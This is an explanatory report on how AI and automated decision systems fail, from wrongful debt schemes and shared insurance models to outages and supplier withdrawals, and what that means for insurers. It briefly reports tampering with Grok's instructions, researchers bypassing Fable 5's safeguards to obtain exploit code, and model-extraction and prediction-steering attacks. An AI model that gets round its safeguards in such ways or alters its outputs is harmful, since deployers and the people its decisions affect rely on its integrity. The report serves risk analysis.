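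The nearest public example of someone altering a shared AI system's answers involves Grok, a chatbot that answers questions rather than deciding insurance claims. In May 2025 its developer, xAI, announced that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions on the social network X without authorisation. After the change, Grok raised a false claim about South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. A single edit affected people across the network, much as critics of shared models fear. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and so strange. A change that slightly lowered the fraud score of one garage's customers would have been much harder to notice.

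### Why real attackers use simple methods

Most of these attackers did not use mathematical methods to evade the systems. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that this is typical. Among other cases, they studied phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In pages that a security company's image-based detector had trouble classifying, they found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo, that did not require a copy of the detector or a calculation of its weaknesses.

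Apruzzese and colleagues also stressed that a model is usually only one part of a company's defences. A spammer may also have to get past limits on new accounts, lists of suspicious addresses and human investigators. Fooling the model may therefore not be enough, and it may not be necessary if the attacker finds a way around the other defences. This supports the view that laboratory success rates exaggerate the danger.

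Simple attacks can still do harm. The tax fraudsters needed purchased photographs, an app and a special phone. Simple methods also require less skill, so more people can use them. Whether a company can safely ignore calculated attacks depends on what happens after it blocks the simple ones. A criminal who can no longer get a blurred logo past the detector has more reason to study how the detector works.

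Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with AI for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), and some reported attacks on systems in use. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, they compared the attacks that researchers study with the ways companies use AI. They found that every type of attack they considered could apply in practice, but that researchers often assumed that attackers had information companies seldom expose.

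Grosse also led *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), which combined earlier incident reports with new ones for a total of 32. Many of the incidents resulted from a failure to follow ordinary security practices. The collection can show what kinds of attack occur, but it is much too small and selective to show how often.

More recent business surveys have larger samples but broader questions. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that 13% of the organisations studied reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know whether they had. The 13% figure is poor evidence of how often attackers change predictions, because all of the roughly 600 organisations had experienced a data breach and so do not represent organisations in general, and because a breach could also be a theft like the one through Drift.

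Kenneally (2025) concludes in *Artificial Insurance* that companies that might insure against AI failures have few past claims on which to base a price. Databases of AI incidents describe cases but don't provide enough numbers to make up for the missing claims data.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

All these sources can include an attack only if somebody noticed it and reported it. Data theft may leave traces in a computer's logs, and the stolen records may turn up for sale, but a forged claim that an insurer has paid usually leaves no such sign.

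Victims may also keep attacks quiet. Swiss Re warns that news of an attack could harm an insurer's reputation even if the attack had little effect. That gives the insurer a reason to record the case as ordinary fraud without mentioning the model. It may also want to avoid teaching other criminals the method.

If victims notice a share d of N attacks and publicly report a share s of those they notice, the expected number of public reports is N × d × s. The table shows how many attacks might have occurred if there were five public reports, using invented values for d and s.

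| Share noticed | Share of those reported | Attacks behind five reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 250 |
| 2% | 10% | 2,500 |

The same problem affects the evidence that attackers prefer simple methods. Suppose criminals carry out 100 simple attacks and 100 sophisticated ones, and victims notice 20% of the simple attacks but only 1% of the others. The record will then contain 20 simple attacks and one sophisticated one, although both were equally common. Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages have a version of this bias, because they came from the detector's doubtful cases, which would not include pages it classified as genuine with high confidence. There is still a good economic reason to believe that attackers prefer simple methods, since a criminal has little to gain from a difficult method while an easy one works.

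An insurer can estimate some of what it has missed by searching for forgeries in two independent ways. Suppose tip-offs reveal 40 forged claims in a year's payments, a separate re-examination of photographs reveals 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The re-examination found 12 of the 40 forgeries revealed by tip-offs, or 30%. If its 30 forgeries are also 30% of the total, there were about 100. The two searches together found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

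This estimate will be too low if the investigators' errors are correlated, with both searches missing the same forgeries, such as the most skilful ones. A random audit with physical inspections would give a better estimate.

Large attacks are harder to hide. If an insurer pays 100,000 small claims a year at an average of £1,500, its bill is £150 million. A gang that collects £84,000 adds less than 0.06%, which nobody would notice in the accounts. But 5,000 forged claims of £2,400 each would cost £12 million, or 8% of the bill, and somebody would probably ask why. If the increase were gradual, the insurer might still mistake it for rising repair costs, particularly if competitors were paying the same gang and reporting the same trend.

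## Wrong predictions applied at scale without an attacker

An attacker who corrupts a decision system wants an institution to keep acting on its wrong outputs. Several institutions have done so by accident. The Australian government, for example, used faulty arithmetic to demand money from about 433,000 people, and took more than four years to stop. Some of these failures are good evidence of how long wrong decisions can last, because courts and inquiries have examined them more closely than investigators have examined most attacks.

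The systems were of very different kinds.

| Case | What produced the output | What followed from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules | Demands for repayment |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Mainly fixed rules | Accusations of fraud, with penalties |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | A machine-learning model for selecting some cases; officials and strict rules for the rest | Demands for repayment |
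| Hurricane models, insurance | Simulations based on science and past claims | Prices and reserves |
| nH Predict, US health insurance | Predictions from past patients' records | Refusals of nursing care, according to a lawsuit |
| Zillow, US housing | Statistical forecasts of house prices | Purchases of houses |

Robodebt and MiDAS, the two clearest cases, mostly followed rules that people had written and did not depend on machine learning. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that automated decisions are older than AI. These two cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a trained model is wrong. They are better evidence about the letters, reviewers and appeals that surround a decision, because an institution would rely on the same safeguards if a trained model made the mistake. Those safeguards might work less well with a trained model, since a lawyer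 can read a faulty rule and explain what is wrong with it, but may not be able to do so with a model's weights.

### Robodebt

Australian social security payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Those records covered longer periods, so the system divided the income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

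Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while unemployed. The system averages her A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), it calculates that she should have received only A$200 a fortnight in benefits. It therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

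Income averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who advised the later inquiry, points out that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The average claim was roughly A$4,070. Other counts of people are higher because they include different groups. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and the class action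 had about 648,000 members, including many whose debts officials had calculated from payslips and bank statements.

The system first sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income figures. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, it treated the averaged figures as true and issued a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the trouble people had finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the department had the power to obtain those documents itself. Instead, it left people to disprove their debts.

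Some people challenged their debts and won. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. It conceded only in November 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later recommended that the agency set up a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions on social security. Without publication, people who received demands could easily be unaware that others had already defeated the same argument.

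In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the department that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it continued for almost three more years. The inquiry also found that a minister's use of the media had discouraged criticism, and that deception involving a government department had influenced a report by the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies.

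Robodebt was therefore an error that officials failed to correct after others had found it. It is still partly unclear how much individual officials knew. In 2021 a judge saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents, and the victims added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. A second judge considered that claim stronger for the years after 2017, but the parties settled before it went to trial. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from the first settlement and the money it had already promised to refund.

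### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan introduced a similar system for unemployment benefits in October 2013. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million, according to a Guardian report reproduced by Boing Boing (2016). It compared claimants' statements with other records and could find them guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case.

It may also have made the same mistake as Robodebt. In a lawsuit against officials and contractors, claimants alleged that it spread a worker's income evenly over a three-month quarter, so that someone who truthfully reported a week without pay appeared to be lying. They also alleged that it sent multiple-choice questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as a reason to find fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, so a person accused of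 wrongly receiving $1,000 might owe $5,000, plus interest.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This meant the system had falsely accused at least 20,000 people.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar error rate of 92%, but this figure comes from appeals, in which only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld. Appeals can exaggerate a system's error rate because innocent people have more reason to appeal. They can also leave out many innocent people, as they did in Michigan. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so some learned of the accusation too late to meet the appeal deadline.

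A larger review in 2017 reduced the problem of selection. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made entirely by the computer were wrong, or about 34,000. Of the 22,589 findings in which staff had some involvement, 44% were still wrong, or nearly 10,000. Human involvement may have prevented many mistakes, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

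The agency did not require employees to review fraud findings until shortly before the state auditor issued a critical report. The later litigation also took years, and in 2022, nine years after MiDAS began, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

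From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, trained on past applications, to give new ones a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who reviewed an application with a high risk score received no explanation of the score. Without one, a reviewer can check whether the paperwork is complete but cannot check the reason for the score, and may search harder for a fault because the score is high.

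The model was only one cause of the affair. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who had received €10,000 in benefits but could not document €200 of her own contribution to childcare costs could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019, so for years an appeal was likely to fail even if the parent had made only a minor mistake.

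A better risk model would have sent some of these parents' files to different officials, or to none, but would not have reduced the penalty. The affair is reasonable evidence that a biased score can subject particular people to a harsh process. Many victims came under suspicion in other ways, so it is weak evidence that machine learning produced most of the wrongful demands.

### How insurers come to share a model's mistakes

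*Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* argues that modelling creates systemic risk when it leads many people in a company or market to act alike, even if each company functions well on its own. The white paper is by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of academics, insurers, brokers and companies that sell models. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, and the insurer Amlin brought the group together in 2015.

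*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Sandberg, 2015), a short account by one of the contributors, describes how this could happen to insurers. People give a model's estimates too much weight, make similar errors in using them, and have fewer models to choose from than the market could support, so a natural disaster or financial shock can hurt many insurers at once.

The working party divides the causes into modelling, organisational and behavioural causes. Modelling causes include data problems. For example, if an insurer does not know what a building is made of, a model may assume the average for the area. The model can then misjudge a whole class of buildings, and the mistake is hard to detect when every company fills in missing data the same way.

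A model can also leave out a kind of loss. In 2011, floods in Thailand shut down factories that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Standard catastrophe models, which estimate losses from natural disasters, did not include claims from businesses whose suppliers could not deliver. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated its total losses from the floods at £1.4 billion.

Insurers use a small number of models partly for organisational reasons. Building a catastrophe model is expensive, so insurers tend to buy from a few specialist vendors, and then have less reason to keep staff who could build or criticise a model. Regulators may question an unusual model more closely than a familiar one. Managers may feel safer with the model their competitors use, because nobody will blame them personally if it fails.

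*Blind Faith* (Leonard, 2015), an article in an insurance trade magazine, quotes an underwriter who complained in 2007 that businesses were relying on a single model with 80% of the market. The underwriter's firm estimated that the worst hurricane to hit Houston could cost $93 billion, and Lloyd's put a similar disaster at $96 billion, but one large vendor's estimate was $42 billion. The two higher figures could both be wrong, but an insurer that saw only the vendor's figure would not have known that estimates differed.

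The working party calls the main behavioural cause "autopilot". People who once estimated risks themselves come to supervise a system that does it instead. They get less practice and feedback, so their skills fade, and new employees may never acquire those skills. The working party suggests asking whether underwriters can estimate a risk before they see the model's answer. If they cannot, their approval is a weak check on that answer.

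Making a model more convenient can lead people to use it on autopilot. An underwriting chief might once have received a quarterly report in which an actuary explained the model's limitations. If he can now call up the same figures every day, he may start to use them for major decisions without the explanation.

People also tend to check surprising answers more carefully than expected ones. Leonard recounts that as the storm Lothar approached Europe in 1999, a German weather system discarded extreme sensor readings as implausible and so underestimated the storm. The white paper describes a similar case at JPMorgan in 2012, when a spreadsheet error halved a measure of market volatility and made the bank's trading risk look smaller at a time when managers wanted the risk figure to fall. An attacker could exploit the same habit by pushing a prediction in the direction its users hope for.

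The working party supports its argument with expert judgement and examples, and does not measure how much of the industry's risk comes from shared models. Many of its members worked on catastrophe models in London, so its account may fit that market better than motor or health insurance. It recognises that models have helped insurers compare risks and offer cheaper cover, so the question is how much independent judgement an insurer keeps after buying one.

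### One vendor's new hurricane model

When one supplier revises a widely used model, it can change many companies' estimates of the same risk. In 2011 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a leading vendor, released version 11 of its US hurricane model. One of the changes was an assumption that storms weaken more slowly after landfall, which raised estimates of inland damage. The effect varied widely by region and type of property. Estimates changed modestly for some insurers and roughly doubled for some portfolios.

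The change came from the revised model, not from a new hurricane or any difference in the insured buildings. It still mattered to insurers, who use these estimates to set prices and decide how much reinsurance, or insurance for insurers, to buy. The new estimates also affected investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The rating agency Standard & Poor's put a number of these bonds under review because the revised model implied a greater chance of loss.

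Suppose 20 insurers each hold enough money and reinsurance to cover an estimated worst-case loss of £400 million. If an update raises the estimate by 50%, each appears to be £200 million short on the same day. They may all try to buy reinsurance at once, which may raise its price even if the old estimate was closer to the truth.

The revision was a scientific update and the new model may have been right, but at least one version was badly wrong for the portfolios whose estimates changed most. The announcement gave insurers and reinsurers time to examine the changes, and many compared RMS's results with those of other vendors or waited before adopting the new version. They would have no such warning if an intruder secretly altered the model, or if an error lowered the loss estimates and gave nobody a reason to complain.

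### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known case in health insurance is still an allegation. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, over its use of a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with earlier ones in a database. Both of the deceased patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private companies provide the government's health insurance for older people.

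The lawsuit claims that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says the insurer stopped paying for his care after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and that they paid about $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide for planning care, and that doctors make the decisions under Medicare's rules.

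In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. The judge also excused the families from first completing Medicare's appeals process. The judge ruled only on whether the case could proceed, and did not find that the program had decided anyone's care or that its predictions were wrong.

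News coverage often repeats the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. The figure is based on how often patients won their appeals, but the lawsuit also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the insurer issued 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. The other 99,800 refusals would go untested, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. In Michigan, later reviews found that the high error rate in appeals was close to the rate in other cases, but there is no comparable review for nH Predict.

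A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the company's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but other changes in policy or in the requests themselves could also have caused it. To determine the cause, an independent reviewer would need to compare a random sample of refusals, including ones that patients accepted, with the program's predictions.

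### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, lost heavily by relying on its own forecasts of house prices. It bought houses directly from their owners, planning to make light repairs and resell them within a few months, and used statistical models to estimate their resale prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then reduced the recorded value of its unsold houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. In November it announced it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of Zillow's workforce. The home-buying business lost $881 million that year.

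Even a forecast with no overall bias can cause losses of this kind. Suppose every house is worth $300,000, and the company's offers are $20,000 too high half the time and $20,000 too low the other half. Owners who know what their houses are worth reject the low offers and accept the high ones, so the company overpays by $20,000 for every house it buys. Real owners are less certain of the value, and some will accept a low offer to sell quickly, but they still know about problems a model may miss, such as noisy neighbours and damp basements.

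They can benefit from the model's mistakes without deceiving anyone. A fraudster who tries many forged claims and keeps the ones that pass exploits the same weakness, because in both cases an outsider helps choose which errors the institution pays for.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Shareholders later alleged in a lawsuit that managers had raised offers above the model's recommendations to buy more houses. If so, some of the loss came from overriding the model, and following its prices more closely might have been safer. The case is good evidence that buying quickly on uncertain forecasts can be expensive, but it does not show how much of the loss the software caused.

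### Why some errors lasted for years

Automation let the public agencies make mistakes faster than people could challenge them. Robodebt made unlawful claims against 433,000 people over 52 months, an average of about 8,300 a month. Even if an appeal had ended the scheme after a year, roughly 100,000 people might already have received a false debt. The 29 tribunal decisions corrected individual cases, but the system continued to issue false debts to other people.

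The agencies also had less reason than Zillow to look for their mistakes. False debts brought in money, and when an innocent person paid one to avoid trouble, the payment looked like a success. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion from a package whose main part was Robodebt, so it hoped for large claims. Zillow bore its own losses and could compare each forecast with the resale price, and it stopped within months.

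Human review did not give the agencies an equivalent test. In the Dutch case, a reviewer could see that the model had flagged a parent as suspicious but not why, and in Michigan many false accusations got through despite some staff involvement. These records do not show whether the employees lacked time, information or the confidence to disagree. Researchers can separate those explanations more easily in experiments where they give reviewers known errors.

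These cases are unusually bad. Errors that an agency corrects quickly seldom lead to a royal commission, so these cases are not evidence of how often automated errors last for years. But they show that an error can continue after many of its victims have recognised it. An attacker who made a fraud model reject honest claims might benefit from the same delay if the insurer treated each complaint as a separate dispute.

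Errors are also harder to notice when an attacker makes an insurer's model accept false claims. Robodebt's victims knew their own earnings and had a reason to object, but a forger whose claim has been paid will not complain. The insurer loses its own money, as Zillow did, but it has no resale price to reveal the mistake.

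## Outages, withdrawn models and estimates of the losses

An outage is much easier to notice than an error like Robodebt's, but an institution that notices one may still have no other way to make decisions. Suppliers often publish exact times for their outages but seldom know what their customers lost, so insurers that cover these losses have to guess some of the most important numbers.

### A bot detector that stopped web traffic

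Cloudflare runs a network that sits between visitors and roughly a fifth of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, much of its traffic stopped for about three hours because of a file used by a machine-learning model. The model estimates whether a person or an automated program sent each request, and website owners can use this estimate, called a bot score, to block programs.

Cloudflare (2025) described the fault in detail the same day. The model bases its predictions on a list of traits, called features. A database query rebuilt this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to every machine on its network so that the model could keep up with new bots. When engineers changed the database's permissions, the query gained access to a second set of tables. It did not specify which database to search, so it began to return duplicate features.

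The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for up to 200. When the new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed instead of ignoring the extra entries or going back to the previous file. Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so its figures do not fully explain the growth.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
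| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:32 | Staff start to investigate |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the fault |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the faulty files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

The same file caused an availability failure for some customers and an integrity failure for others. Visitors to websites on the newer version of Cloudflare's software got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also turned away large numbers of real people. Websites on the older version that did not use the score were unaffected.

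Cloudflare's staff took nearly three hours to find the cause, partly because the fault looked like an attack. At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected that somebody was flooding both systems with traffic.

Most customers could not log in to their settings control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. Customers who wanted to switch off their bot rules might therefore have been unable to. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether employees had moved work to personal devices. A company that leaves a hurried workaround in place may give attackers a new weakness to exploit.

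Outside monitoring supports the main facts. ThousandEyes (2025), which tracks internet outages, saw services begin to fail at about 11:30 and linked the errors to the bot detector's attempts to evaluate requests. Cloudflare had put the detector's model in the path of ordinary web traffic, and the newer software could not continue without it. Nobody had deceived the model, and its predictions were not the original problem.

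Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers and to add more switches to turn features off across the network. Letting traffic through unscored for a few hours would probably have been a reasonable fallback for most websites. It would be a worse choice for an insurer's fraud model, because a forger who noticed the outage could submit claims unchecked.

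### CrowdStrike as a benchmark for losses

Few outages have good loss estimates. The usual benchmark is the failure of 19 July 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. It was not an AI failure, as Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* notes, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, found no evidence that AI had played a role.

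The fault resembled Cloudflare's. The update expected 21 inputs, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, so the disruption lasted days at some companies.

Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash directly cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of this. Guy Carpenter put insured losses worldwide at $300 million to $1 billion. CyberCube, which sells models of cyber risk to insurers, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. All three made their estimates soon after the crash, before insurers had settled most claims.

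An AI supplier's outage would probably cost each customer less than the CrowdStrike outage did. When a computer crashes, staff also lose the records and email they would need to work by hand, while an insurer that loses only its damage model can still open its files and telephone a garage. Once the supplier repairs a hosted model, it works again for every customer. But the CrowdStrike figures are a poor guide to what a corrupted model would cost, because the computers stopped instead of giving false answers, so the figures include no losses from wrong decisions.

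### An outage at OpenAI

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed or became unreliable for 4 hours and 22 minutes. OpenAI later attributed the outage to new monitoring software, which had overloaded the system that manages its computers. Engineers soon identified the problem but, like Cloudflare's customers, had lost the tool they needed to fix it, because they could only remove the software through the overloaded system.

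OpenAI measured how long its services were down but not how many decisions its customers had to delay. Guy Carpenter's paper says only that ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 affected thousands of users.

When staff can do only part of a model's work, the backlog grows with each day of an outage. If an insurer's model normally decides 900 claims each working day and adjusters can handle only 150, a one-day outage leaves 750 people waiting, and the model can clear their claims quickly once it is running again. After 12 working days, 9,000 people are waiting, some without a usable car.

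### A model withdrawn after three days

A supplier may also have to withdraw a model that works. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government order received that day barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which a small group of partners used for cyber defence. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models remained available.

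Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models could do the same. Those tests are relevant evidence, but the company had an obvious interest in the result. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the controls on the company's response to problems with the release.

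The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

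These letters can take effect quickly. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the export-control chief, said they do not necessarily go through the same multi-department review as a licence application. Customers had no notice, so they had no time to test a replacement.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user receives the model's answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy the model by collecting enough answers, as in the extraction attacks described earlier. The essay finds this argument weak because export rules on releasing technology to foreigners exempt finished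 programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

Legal doubts did not help customers in the short term, because Anthropic had to comply at once and a court challenge takes time. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Customers had been without it for nearly three weeks, about six times as long as it had been available.

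One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Business Today (2026) reports that the US company's software developers were in Canada and lost access to the models, and that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion called Fable 5 "integral" to building and running its platform. Legion wanted a court to suspend the order, so it had a reason to describe its losses in strong terms. It could also still use Anthropic's older models, and it had used Fable 5 for at most three days.

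Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could use it, whether or not they depended on it. Few institutions could have tested a new model and built a decision system around it by 12 June. Withdrawing a model that insurers had used for two years would be a better test of dependence and would probably be much more disruptive.

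Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and said it would also block more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. A company that uses Fable 5 to write or check software could therefore get answers from either model and would need to test both.

Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have helped, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Anthropic also had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services. Using a different developer's model offers more protection, but perhaps not full protection, because governments can affect several rival suppliers at once, even if their models share no technical fault. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government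 had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### How US agencies replaced Claude

A few months earlier, on 27 February 2026, President Trump had told most US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately and given the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS. He gave the order because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, backed the decision and said that building resilient AI required "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls".

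Several agencies switched within days. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Federal Housing Finance Agency also stopped using Anthropic's products, as did Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies it oversees. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) adds that State Department employees who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March to move them.

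TechRadar reports that StateChat had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that, after the switch, its data ended in May 2024. An employee who asked about a government elected in 2025 could therefore get an outdated answer unless someone supplied newer documents. The switch avoided an availability failure but made some integrity failures more likely.

The switch suggests that agencies could quickly replace a general chatbot when they already had access to other suppliers. It is weaker evidence about systems that make decisions. FedScoop reports that the affected uses ranged from coding assistance to workflow automation, and that agencies would have to change or retire them. The number of tools that agencies retired without a replacement would be better evidence of their dependence than how quickly they switched chatbots.

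The Pentagon had a harder task because Claude was already part of systems on its classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Contractors could therefore lose access to Claude for defence work even if they had no part in the dispute.

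Courts ruled differently on the two designations, which were made under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California rejected one because the law required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered only what it did. The judges did not bar its products from the rest of the government.

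The Pentagon feared that a supplier might change a model so that it stopped doing work the customer needed. Any organisation that rents a model faces a similar risk, whether the supplier acts on principle, to save money or under government orders. The court found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, which is different from finding that Anthropic had secretly made Claude give worse answers.

### Estimating a shared loss

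Insurers use the term "accumulation" for a large number of claims from one cause. To estimate the losses from an accumulation, they imagine an event and work out how many customers it would affect, how long it would last and how much each customer would lose. They then apply their policy terms. For example, cover for income lost through a supplier's outage usually starts only after a waiting period of several hours.

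Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses and 30% of them use the same AI supplier. Those that cannot work without the supplier lose £5,000 for every hour it is down, and their policies start to pay after eight hours. The table shows the insurer's total payout.

| Length of outage | 5% of users cannot work | 20% cannot work | 60% cannot work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | £0 | £0 | £0 |
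| 12 hours | £3 million | £12 million | £36 million |
| 72 hours | £48 million | £192 million | £576 million |

This insurer would have paid nothing for OpenAI's outage or the main part of Cloudflare's, because both ended within eight hours. The Fable 5 suspension lasted much longer, but many cyber policies exclude losses caused by government action.

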